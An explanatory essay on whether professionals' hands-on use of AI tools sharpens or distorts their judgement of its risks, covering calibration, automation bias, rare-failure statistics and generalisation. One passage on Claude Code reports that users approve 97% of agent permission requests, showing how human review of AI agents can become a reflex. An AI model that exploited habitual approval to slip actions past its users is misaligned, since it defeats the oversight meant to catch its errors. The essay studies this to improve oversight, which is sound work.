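# Whether hands-on familiarity with AI tools improves or distorts professionals' risk judgements

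## What familiarity, risk judgement and calibration mean

Hands-on familiarity with AI is the experience people gain by using AI tools themselves. Lawyers, doctors, officials and legislators increasingly draw on it when asked how risky AI is, but research is mixed on whether it improves their answers. Suppose a solicitor has used a chatbot nearly every working day for a year to draft letters, summarise witness statements and look for case law. Twice it has given her a case that does not exist, a typical hallucination (false content that a language model presents as fact). Her firm is now writing a policy on AI, and the managing partner asks her how risky the chatbot is.

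She will probably have an answer ready. It is harder to know how much to trust it, partly because the partner is asking several questions at once, and partly because a year of use is easy to confuse with other qualifications she may not have.

### Familiarity, knowledge, training and expertise

Hands-on familiarity means only that a person has used AI tools. It is separate from AI knowledge, which is an understanding of how the systems work, and from formal training, which means a course or a certificate. A statistician who can explain how developers train a language model may never have used one to prepare a case, while a solicitor may have done so two hundred times without any formal training or any idea why the model invents rulings. Use without formal training is common with automated tools. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) points out that drivers often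 receive new assistance features through a software update with some written notes and no exam.

Domain expertise is skill in the professional subject itself. A retired judge who has never used a chatbot may see that a supposed appeal ruling gets the law wrong. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most participants said they could generally tell when ChatGPT was right, especially on subjects they already knew. One participant instead judged by whether the wording seemed "weird". These are self-assessments, but they suggest that much apparent skill with the tool is knowledge of the subject.

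AI literacy is the hardest of these terms to keep separate because it overlaps with the others. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) cites a common definition of it as the competencies to evaluate AI critically, communicate and collaborate with it, and use it as a tool. Researchers measure it with knowledge tests or, often, by asking people to rate themselves. Someone can score well on a knowledge test after a good course and very little use. Knowledge and use can also affect opinion differently. The paper describes earlier work on ChatGPT in which people who knew more about the tool perceived greater risks, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits.

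Surveys that ask about "familiarity" can blur the difference between using AI tools and feeling familiar with them. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults that asked about the two separately. Use of generative AI had no statistically detectable effect on whether people thought it often makes mistakes. But people who called themselves very familiar with it had 2.64 times the odds of thinking so, compared with people who were not familiar. The very familiar also had 2.34 times the odds of placing high trust in the results. These findings are compatible, since a tool that often errs may still be good enough for many jobs. The statistical model also adjusted for how useful and exciting people found AI. If using a tool changes opinions by making it seem useful, that adjustment would hide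 part of the effect of use.

### Three judgements inside one question

A risk judgement is an estimate of how likely a failure is and how bad its consequences would be. The managing partner could be asking the solicitor for three different ones:

- Is this output wrong? (Does the case on page four of this draft exist?)
- How often does this tool fail in my work?
- How dangerous is AI at large, across everyone who uses it and everything they use it for?

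Someone who is good at spotting wrong outputs may still misjudge the failure rate. The solicitor may recognise every invented case that she looks up and still have the rate wrong, because she looks up only some of them. She knows only her noticed failure rate, the share of uses in which she saw a failure. As long as she never mistakes a sound output for a faulty one, this is at most the true rate, and it may be far below it. The remedy is verification, which means checking an output against an independent source, such as a law report, before relying on it. Of the 890 people who gave Kelley and colleagues a usable answer about checking, 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues note that such selective checking may miss the errors that do not look suspicious.

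A good estimate of the error rate does not identify which outputs are wrong. A solicitor who knows that one citation in ten is bad knows she should check them, but not which to check first.

She can infer even less about AI in general from her own work, because her failure rate comes from one tool, a few kinds of task and one person's way of asking. Concluding from it that AI is safe, or hopeless, would be overgeneralisation, which means drawing a conclusion about many tasks or systems from a few unrepresentative encounters. She has also learned more about how often failures occur than about how much harm they do, since she caught both invented cases and lost perhaps ten minutes on each. Her failure rate also leaves out the harm AI can do when it gives users what they ask for, such as a convincing lie for a fraudster.

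Li and colleagues found this kind of pattern when they asked 960 US adults what could go wrong with generative AI. Of these adults, 93% used at least one generative AI tool, and 57% of those users considered themselves proficient. Participants readily mentioned hallucinations and poor output but rarely mentioned malicious use or developers' questionable data collection. Non-users raised data collection more often than users did. The sample was far more familiar with AI than the US public, so its percentages do not apply to the public as a whole. The pattern is still plausible, because people know best the failures they encounter themselves.

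Conversely, an official who reads incident reports all day may understand the dangers of AI in general very well but be unable to tell whether a chatbot has given the wrong dose of a drug.

### Calibration and discrimination

Judging AI output accurately takes both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between someone's stated confidence and how often the outputs are right. If a person is well calibrated, 90% of the outputs they call 90% likely to be right are right. Discrimination is the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, show by example that calibration does not imply discrimination. A model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't be used to find the errors.

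The same holds for people. Suppose two lawyers, Adams and Baker, each receive a memo with 100 citations, 10 of them faulty. Adams gives every citation a 10% chance of being faulty. Baker gives 20 citations a 40% chance and the other 80 a 2.5% chance, and 8 of the 20 and 2 of the 80 turn out to be faulty. Both lawyers are perfectly calibrated. But if each has time to look up only 20 citations, Adams, choosing at random, will find 2 faulty ones on average, while Baker will find 8 by checking the 20 she rated riskiest.

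Discrimination without calibration is possible too. A third lawyer, Clark, sorts the citations into the same two piles as Baker but puts the chances of a fault at 90% and 30%. She will find the same eight bad citations, but she expects 42 faulty citations where there are 10, so she will tell her firm that the tool's error rate is more than four times what it is. The firm should rely on Clark rather than Adams to pick which citations to check, but on Adams rather than Clark to estimate the error rate for its policy.

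Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured both calibration and discrimination in people who judged chatbot answers. For calibration, they grouped the judgements into bands by stated confidence and averaged each band's gap between mean confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to bands with more judgements. A perfect score is 0, which Adams and Baker would get, while Clark would score 0.32. For discrimination, the researchers used the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With ties counted as half, Adams would score 0.5, and Baker and Clark 0.83.

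Participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60 at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, barely better than guessing. The models' internal confidence, which participants could not see, scored 0.75 to 0.78. On multiple-choice questions, participants also mostly overestimated how accurate the models were. Longer explanations made participants more confident without helping them spot errors. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all long since surpassed, and most participants had no specialist knowledge of the questions. Experts who could look things up would presumably do better. The result is most useful for showing how little an answer's wording reveals about whether it is true, since busy users often look only at the wording.

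### Trust, reliance and the two ways to go wrong

Trust is the attitude that an automated agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable, according to a standard definition used by Romeo and Conti (2025) in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the agent's output. People's trust in a system often doesn't match their reliance on it. A junior doctor may distrust a triage tool but follow it because the hospital requires it, and Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that people may have to rely on systems they do not trust highly. People also accept advice despite reservations about the system that gives it, according to research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026).

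In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between people's stated reliance on an AI system and their tendency to follow its recommendations was 0.425, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in that tendency. If a managing partner asks a solicitor how much she trusts a chatbot, her answer will be only a rough guide to how she uses it.

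Automation bias is over-reliance on an automated aid, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the user follows wrong advice, as when a lawyer files a brief citing a case that an AI tool invented. In an error of omission, the user misses something the aid did not flag, as when a contract-review tool misses a ruinous clause and nobody reads the page. Both errors can also occur without AI. Kahn and colleagues cite the UK Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. People accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence against them.

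Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which a person rejects an automated aid's advice even though it is right, or more reliable than the alternative. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who dismisses an accurate AI diagnosis. The patient may die as a result, just as they may if a doctor accepts a false diagnosis.

Put together, these terms give four possible outcomes each time someone receives advice:

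| | User follows the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Over-reliance means following wrong advice and under-reliance means rejecting right advice, so reducing one does not necessarily reduce the other. If a tool is right 80 times in 100 and a user follows 90% of its advice without telling good from bad, she follows 18 wrong pieces of advice and rejects 8 right ones, making 26 mistakes. If a scare then makes her warier and she follows only 60%, she follows 12 wrong pieces and rejects 32 right ones, making 44 mistakes. Her over-reliance has fallen by a third, but her decisions are worse overall. If she had instead learned to tell good advice from bad, and followed 90% of the right advice but only 40% of the wrong, she would make 16 mistakes.

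This count weights all mistakes equally, but they are seldom equally serious. A lawyer who cites a fake case in a filing risks far more than one who spends an hour redoing research the tool got right, so using the tool less across the board can still be sensible. That makes the lawyer more cautious, but it isn't evidence of better judgement.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. The researchers tried adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertain words, and giving advice that only implied its answer. These measures generally reduced over-reliance but also reduced useful reliance. Only the plain disclaimer improved both kinds of reliance, and it did so on the logic questions but not on the beans. The model's age matters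 little here because the researchers chose how often its advice was wrong. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that techniques that make people think before they accept advice can similarly reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance.

Reliance can also rise on both correct and incorrect advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and specifications. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed, so agreement did not indicate whether its advice was correct. Participants who could see that the sources agreed still followed the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing the sources disagree did not change their decisions.

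This research is limited as evidence about professionals in two ways. Researchers often measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) observes, so a study that reports a drop in one may not have measured the other. And 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. The same review explains why most of the studies record a person's own answer before showing the advice. If the solicitor already believed that a case existed, her accepting the chatbot's agreement reveals little about whether she can judge the chatbot.

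### Two hypotheses about use

One hypothesis is that using AI tools corrects misconceptions. People start with ideas from advertising or alarming headlines, then adjust them as they see the tools succeed and fail. The opposing hypothesis is that use makes people overconfident, because most outputs look fine, some errors go unnoticed, and people become comfortable with the tools faster than they learn about them.

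One respondent to Kelley and colleagues always checks the tool's responses because they had "been given references that didn't exist". Another checked at first but came to trust the responses more after long use. These accounts don't show which respondent is right about how far to trust the tool.

The correction hypothesis depends on failures changing what people do, and they can. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 people used a diagram-making AI with error rates of 10%, 30% or 50%. People who observed more errors used it less. But the result concerns only errors that people observed, and people can use a tool less without knowing when to use it.

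On the other side, Kahn and colleagues cite behavioural research in which a little familiarity with a technology can produce overconfidence in it. They also describe how Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tested the company's Autopilot driving system in the weeks before its first fatal US crash in 2016. He wrote afterwards, "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits". This is one anecdote, and his attention slipped even though he might have estimated Autopilot's failure rate accurately if asked. The experimental evidence on automation bias is mixed. Romeo and Conti report from earlier reviews that experience may reduce over-reliance, though experienced users still show it.

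If the correction hypothesis is right, users' estimates of the failure rate should move towards the measured rate as they gain experience, whether they started too high or too low. Their discrimination should also improve, so that they follow less wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice. If the confidence hypothesis is right, users should become more certain without becoming more accurate, or check less even though the tool still makes the same errors. Growing trust does not decide between the hypotheses, because a user who has correctly learned that a tool is good will also trust it more. A survey in which frequent users worry less does not decide between them either, since people who worry less may be the ones who choose to use AI. Both hypotheses could also be true of the same person. A year of use might improve the solicitor's sense of how often the chatbot fails and also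 weaken her habit of checking each answer.

The best test would follow the same people over time and compare their confidence in AI outputs with whether researchers know those outputs to be correct. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) did this on a small scale with 418 British lay people, who each judged 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. It found no evidence that calibration improved with experience. The cases participants happened to see explained more of the differences in calibration than the information they received beforehand. This is weak support for the confidence hypothesis at most, because the study could not produce a reliable statistical model of how calibration changed from case to case, and judging 15 cases in a single session is very different from a year of daily use in one's own profession.

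## What a user's own cases can show about rare failures

The solicitor's year with the chatbot gives her only a sample of its outputs. If she has used it 200 times and noticed two invented cases, her observed failure rate is 1%. How close that is to the true rate depends partly on luck and partly on how many of the 200 outputs she checked.

### How rare failures stay out of sight

Even a user who notices every failure may, by luck, never encounter a rare one. If a tool fails in a share p of uses, and the uses are independent, the chance that n uses in a row all go well is (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 100 uses without a failure is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so more than a third of people who use the tool 100 times could honestly report that it has never failed them.

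The chance of seeing no failures depends on how the failure rate compares with the number of uses:

| True failure rate | 20 uses | 200 uses | 2,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 13% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 82% | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 98% | 82% |

Someone who uses a tool 2,000 times, which could take years, still has an 82% chance of never seeing a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses. Yet 1,000 such users will together use it two million times and see about 200 failures. Most of these users will have seen none, while a regulator who collects reports from all of them may have many. The users and the regulator can then disagree about how risky the tool is without anyone being careless or dishonest.

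A doctor can give thousands of vaccinations without seeing a rare side effect. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) gives the example of a seizure that follows 2 in every 10,000 vaccinations against measles, mumps and rubella. A doctor would have to give 3,466 injections to have an even chance of seeing one such seizure, and 23,024 to have a 99% chance. AI developers have the same problem on a larger scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model may give only safe answers in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. The researchers estimated how likely each test query was to produce the bad behaviour and extrapolated from the riskiest ones. This let them forecast failures at up to 1,000 times the number of queries tested. An ordinary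 user sees one answer at a time and has no such estimates.

### The rule of three

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a run with no failures. Setting the chance of a clean record, (1 − p)^n, to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate when someone sees no failures in n uses, and statisticians call it the rule of three. After 300 clean uses, the bound is 1%. If the true rate were any higher, a record that clean would occur less than 5% of the time.

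*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that the rule's origin is unknown, but that it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975. Drug-safety staff use it to set an upper limit on the rate of a side effect that never appears in a trial. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. The rule does not apply directly to the solicitor, because she has seen two failures, but the same method gives an upper limit of about 3%, three times the rate she noticed.

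A clean record is better evidence about the next use than about a policy of repeated use. Hertwig and Wulff give the example of someone who has lived below Mount Vesuvius for 20 quiet years. By a standard formula for predicting the next event from past ones, that resident can be 99.9% sure that tomorrow will be quiet. But that doesn't help much in deciding whether to move away. Likewise, a user who has seen 300 good letters can reasonably expect the next one to be good, but a firm that sends 50,000 a year could still be sending hundreds of bad ones.

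### When the arithmetic fails

These calculations assume that uses are independent, the tool stays the same, and the sample is representative. Real use can break all these assumptions, which usually makes a record without failures weaker evidence than it looks.

Failures often come in clusters. Suppose a lawyer's 200 uses cover 20 legal matters, with ten similar requests in each, and the chatbot either handles a matter correctly or doesn't. She then has something closer to 20 independent observations than 200, and her upper bound on the failure rate is about 15% instead of 1.5%. Failures may also depend on the task. If a tool never fails on letters but fails on one in ten requests about obscure case law, a user who makes a tenth of her requests about such case law and the rest about letters will see an overall failure rate of 1%, while a colleague who uses the tool only for that research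 will see 10%.

Users also choose which tasks they give an AI tool, which affects how often they see it fail. A solicitor who has learned not to ask a chatbot about tribunal decisions will see fewer failures from then on, and may conclude that the chatbot has improved. The developer may in fact have improved it or made it worse, so the failure rate a user saw last year may be out of date.

Pooling many users' cases helps only if people report what they see. *Missing data as data* uses burglary as an example. If 99% of a city's residents report that they haven't been burgled, burglary there is at least rare, provided they are telling the truth. If only 10% report this and the rest say nothing, the evidence is much weaker. Similarly, an empty incident log at a law firm could mean that the chatbot is reliable or that nobody reports its errors.

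### What checking does to the noticed rate

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who combine drug studies, recommends asking two things about any claim that a drug had no side effects: how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule of three accounts for the number of patients, but not for how thoroughly anyone looked.

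For an AI user, thoroughness has two parts, and both reduce what she sees:

noticed failure rate = true failure rate × share of outputs checked × chance that a check finds the error

Suppose a tool fails in 2% of uses and a check finds 80% of errors. Over 500 uses, the tool will make ten errors on average, and a user who checks every output will find eight of them. If she then cuts back to checking a random quarter of the outputs, she will find only two in the next 500 uses. The tool would seem four times as reliable to her, even though its failure rate hadn't changed.

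If a user picks which outputs to check, the formula should use the share of faulty outputs she checks. A user who chooses well may check a quarter of all outputs but half of the faulty ones, in which case she will notice 0.8%.

The rule of three also gives too low an upper bound when errors can go unnoticed. Suppose a colleague has noticed no failures in 300 uses, but he checked only a random quarter of them and had an 80% chance of catching any error in those he checked. His record is equivalent to 300 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 60 fully observed uses, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 5% rather than 1%.

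A user can easily fix part of the problem by dividing the errors she finds by the number of outputs she checks instead of the number of uses. If she chooses which outputs to check at random, that figure stays at 1.6% however few she checks. It is still too low by the share of errors her checks miss, which is hard to estimate because she doesn't know what she missed.

### The loop between trust and checking

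A user who trusts a tool more may check it less. She then notices fewer failures, which seems to justify trusting it even more. In the example above, suppose she checks everything at first and notices a failure rate of 1.6%. If she then checks only half, the rate she notices falls to 0.8%, even though the tool hasn't changed. Checking less seems to have been right, so she might cut back to a quarter and notice only 0.4%. This can continue until she learns of a failure other than through her own checks, for example when opposing counsel can't find a case she cited.

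The evidence that people behave this way is mixed. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers and collected 936 examples of how they used generative AI at work. Higher confidence in the AI was associated with less critical thinking, and higher confidence in one's own ability with more. This is consistent with trust leading to less checking, but the workers were reporting on their own thinking, and the survey could not show whether the confidence or the change in thinking came first.

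Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, found no such link among 153 frequent chatbot users. The correlation between trusting a chatbot's answers and double-checking them was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). When Pyae removed five people who had given the same answer to every question, it became −0.12, still not statistically significant. These results make a strong link unlikely in this group, but the survey measured trust and checking with one question each, and 70% of the respondents were students. It also surveyed people only once, so it couldn't test the loop, which is about how the same person changes over time.

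It is also unclear how much people check AI output. In Pyae's survey, 67% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it. The two studies covered different groups and used different questions, and people may overstate how much they check.

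Records of behaviour avoid that last problem. Anthropic, an AI developer, has published data on Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users, according to Anthropic's text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). These users seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in, though they may also be giving the agent harder tasks. The change may be sensible, but stepping in only works for errors that are visible while the agent is running.

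Checking can become less effective as it becomes routine, even if people keep doing it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests and suggests that review can become a habit. Most requests are probably harmless, and Anthropic was arguing for a feature that replaces manual approval. But if approval becomes a reflex, users will still check every request and feel as careful as ever, while each check becomes less likely to catch a problem.

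### Learning odds from experience

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) tested how people use samples they collect themselves. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, they asked 100 students at the Technion in Haifa to choose between pairs of gambles. Half the students read a description of each gamble with its odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons. Each click was free and drew one outcome from that button's gamble, and students could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play once for money.

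In one pair, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is a little like choosing between a tedious manual job and a tool that occasionally fails badly. The gamble is slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. It was chosen by 36% of the students who read the odds and 72% of those who learned about the options only by clicking on them. Across six pairs of gambles, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if people who learn from experience underweight rare events.

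Short samples explain much of this. Students typically drew 15 times per pair, or about seven times per button, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its odds predicted. All 12 students who saw the 32-point loss less often than expected took that gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected.

Small samples can mislead most people even when the samples are accurate on average. Hertwig and colleagues calculate what happens if 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of the rare outcome. About 285 will see it twice, which is the correct frequency. Another 323 will see it more often, and 392 will see it once or never. If these people were lawyers and the rare outcome were a chatbot inventing a case, more of them would overestimate the chatbot's reliability than underestimate it.

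Researchers disagree about whether short samples fully explain the effect. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, reanalysed the original data. Prospect theory, a leading account of risky choice, holds that people give small probabilities too much weight, which seems to contradict the students' behaviour. But when Fox and Hadar used the frequencies each student had seen instead of the true odds, most choices fitted the theory. They then repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the odds. The estimates were typically within about 6 percentage points of what the students had seen, so the students had read their samples accurately, but the samples were unrepresentative. Fox and Hadar concluded that the effect was almost entirely sampling error.

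Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. They found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap between choices based on described odds and choices based on experience. In 36% of cases, people who could stop sampling when they liked did so before they had seen every possible outcome. But a gap averaging 14.8 percentage points remained in studies that had reduced or removed sampling error, for example by having everyone draw 100 times, compared with about 20 points in ordinary studies that offered a gamble against a sure thing. The remaining gap is hard to interpret because some of the methods for removing sampling error had side effects. It may arise because people give recent draws more weight, but only 10 of 21 studies found that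 they did.

The dispute matters for AI because each possible cause has a different remedy. If small samples are the only cause, giving a user pooled figures from thousands of others should fix the problem. If people also give too little weight to rare events when they decide, a user who knows the true failure rate may still act as if it were lower. *Self‐truncated sampling produces more moderate covariation judgment and related decision* cites research in which people overestimated how often rare events happened but still gave them too little weight in their choices. The solicitor might therefore give the managing partner a good estimate of the failure rate and still file a brief without checking it.

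The button experiments differ from AI use in two ways. The students did not know that a rare loss existed until they drew it, while most lawyers have by now heard of invented cases, which may make them more careful. *The role of information search and its influence on risk preferences* describes an experiment in which people who learned the odds from experience, but knew in advance that a rare bad outcome was possible, were unusually reluctant to gamble. The paper offers this knowledge as one explanation. But the buttons showed every loss immediately, whereas a chatbot's user sees many failures only if she checks. The failures she misses add to the sampling error found in these experiments.

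### The hot stove effect

The effects described so far make tools look safer than they are. Experience can also make a tool look worse than it is, because people stop using things that disappoint them. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after the cat that sits on a hot stove once and never goes near a stove again, even a cold one. Someone who overrates a tool keeps using it and discovers the mistake, while someone who underrates it stops using it and so doesn't get the experience that would correct their opinion.

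Suppose 1,000 lawyers each try three requests on a tool that fails 10% of the time, and quit if any of the three fails. About 271 will quit, believing on average that the tool fails 37% of the time. The other 729 will keep using it and, if they notice every failure, eventually learn that the rate is 10%. The average belief across all 1,000 is then about 17%, even though every lawyer has drawn a reasonable conclusion from what they saw.

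Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that using a disappointing option less, without quitting it altogether, is enough to bias people's estimates of it downward. In one of his examples, learners draw two payoffs from a distribution whose true average is zero. They draw ten more if the first two average above zero, but only one more if they don't. Every learner averages all their payoffs, yet 59% end up with an average below zero, because a bad start makes up two-thirds of a learner's record while a good start makes up only a sixth. The bias shrinks as sample sizes grow.

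Denrell also proves the reverse: people who collect more observations after a bad start than after a good one end up with too favourable a view on average. Trust can affect checking in this way. A lawyer whose first ten checks find nothing may stop checking and keep an estimate that is too favourable, while one whose first checks turn up errors will probably check more and correct an estimate that is too pessimistic. So even dividing errors found by outputs checked will not fully protect users from this bias if they decide how much to check by how well things are going. Distrust makes people use a tool less but check it more, and these responses push their beliefs in opposite directions.

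A solicitor whose firm requires her to use the chatbot will continue to collect evidence after a bad experience, and her caution may wear off. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study of young drivers who drove less riskily for at least two months after a severe collision. In the third month their risky driving increased again, though not to its earlier level. Giving up early isn't always a mistake, however. Denrell and March note that people who are slower to drop a disappointing option make the hot stove error less often but persist longer with options that really are bad.

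### What personal samples show well

People's own cases are good evidence about failures that are frequent and obvious. If a tool fails once in five uses, the chance that the first 20 uses all go well is only about 1%. After 100 uses with 20 visible failures, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 13% to 29%, which is precise enough for many decisions about a drafting tool. If the chatbot ignores her firm's letter format or confuses the claimant with the defendant, the solicitor sees the mistake when she reads the letter. A programmer whose new code crashes finds out in seconds. But if a badly drafted clause comes before a court three years later, the solicitor learns of the mistake too late for this year's policy.

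Even quick feedback can mislead a user who sees only one side of a comparison. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) examined whether people can tell when AI saves them time on simple tasks. People who chose to use AI took about seven seconds longer, and reported more effort, than those who did the work themselves. Using AI on earlier tasks made people more likely to use it again, but did not make their expectations about effort measurably more accurate. Because participants chose for themselves, the time difference may partly reflect slower workers choosing AI more often. Still, a user who always uses AI never learns how long the work would have taken without it. To find out, she would have to do some of it by hand and time it.

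## How people generalise from a few encounters with AI

Even a well-measured failure rate covers only the tasks a user has tried, but the solicitor also has to judge the chatbot on tasks she hasn't yet given it. Suppose it has correctly summarised a 90-page lease in a minute, which would take a trainee most of a day, and she now wants it to count the working days to a filing deadline. She can't assume that it will count them correctly, although she could safely assume this of a trainee who had written the same summary.

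### Uneven ability

People who are good at one thing are often good at similar things, but AI tools can excel at some problems and fail on others much like them, as The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this "jagged intelligence" in 2024, according to O'Toole's *Phrase* (2026).

Tasks that are hard for people can be easy for models, and vice versa. *Artificial Effort* (2026) reports results for 23 language models on tasks used in economics experiments. The models averaged 100% on addition and 94% on decoding letters, but were weak at visual search tasks such as counting zeros, which people find less demanding. The newest models may do better, but the effort each task takes a person would not have predicted this pattern.

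*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) notes that small changes in phrasing, length or format can turn a success into a failure in ways that are hard to foresee. A good answer is therefore imperfect evidence that an AI tool will answer the same question well when it is worded differently.

Researchers can predict some of the unevenness in AI performance if they measure enough of it. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes an "ability profile", a record of a model's strengths and weaknesses that can be used to forecast its success on tasks that are new to the model. An ordinary user has to guess how a model will perform on other tasks from only a handful of encounters.

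### The human generalization function

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use a model's answer to one question to form a belief about how it will do on another. They called the rule people follow the "human generalization function".

Each participant first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. The researchers then showed how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. Participants did this for 15 pairs of questions. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard AI tests and ranged from law and medicine to keeping track of players who swap positions in a football match.

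In a pilot by Vafa and colleagues using random pairs of questions, people mostly didn't change their estimates. This is some evidence against the idea that people overgeneralise, since they seem to treat most questions as unrelated. To learn more about the exceptions, the researchers collected the rest of their data in stages, using earlier answers to pick pairs that were more likely to change people's estimates. Their 18,972 examples show how people generalise when they do, but not how often they do it in ordinary life.

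Changes in people's estimates were fairly predictable. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict whether a person's estimate would change, given the two questions and whether the observed answer was right. On 492 test pairs it scored 0.81 for discrimination (guessing scores 0.5). A simpler method that used only whether the observed answer was right scored 0.60. People's generalisations therefore follow a shared pattern that depends on what the questions are about. Wrong answers also had more influence than right ones. Across 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted an average 46% chance that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

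A more capable model can produce worse results if people generalise badly from what they have seen it do. In an example adapted from the paper, model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. After a few trials, users correctly give A only arithmetic, but they see B do advanced calculus and give it all their mathematics. If they have ten questions of each kind, A gets 10 right and none wrong, while B gets 20 right and 10 wrong. Users are better off with B if mistakes are harmless, but better off with A if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

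Vafa and colleagues scored eight language models on how well users' confidence matched each model's right and wrong answers, using BERT's predictions in place of real users. They varied how heavily wrong answers counted. For users who would rely on a model when they were at least 50% sure of it, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 0.466. For users who insist on 99% certainty, which amounts to counting a wrong answer 99 times as heavily as a right one, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392.

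These models have since been superseded, and the reversal was slight. GPT-4 still led when users required 90% certainty, and the scores came from a sample of 500 question pairs. The similarity between the models may matter more than their ranking. At the strictest setting, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. The figures imply that users put the chance of a right answer to those questions at a little over 60% on average, whichever model they were judging.

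No direct replication with newer models seems to have appeared, so it is unknown whether today's best models are easier or harder to predict. The experiment also tested how people generalise from a single answer, while the solicitor has seen 200. Vafa and colleagues expected that people might generalise differently as they came to understand language models better.

### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

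When people generalise, they go partly by how hard a task would be for a person. This works well for judging people. Suppose half of a firm's trainees are strong and half are weak. The strong ones get 95% of easy tasks and 80% of hard tasks right, and the weak ones get 60% and 20%. A partner who knows nothing about a trainee should expect success on a hard task half the time. If the trainee then fails a hard task, the chance of success on the next hard task drops to 32%. If the trainee fails an easy task instead, the chance of success on a hard task drops to 27%, because strong trainees rarely fail easy tasks.

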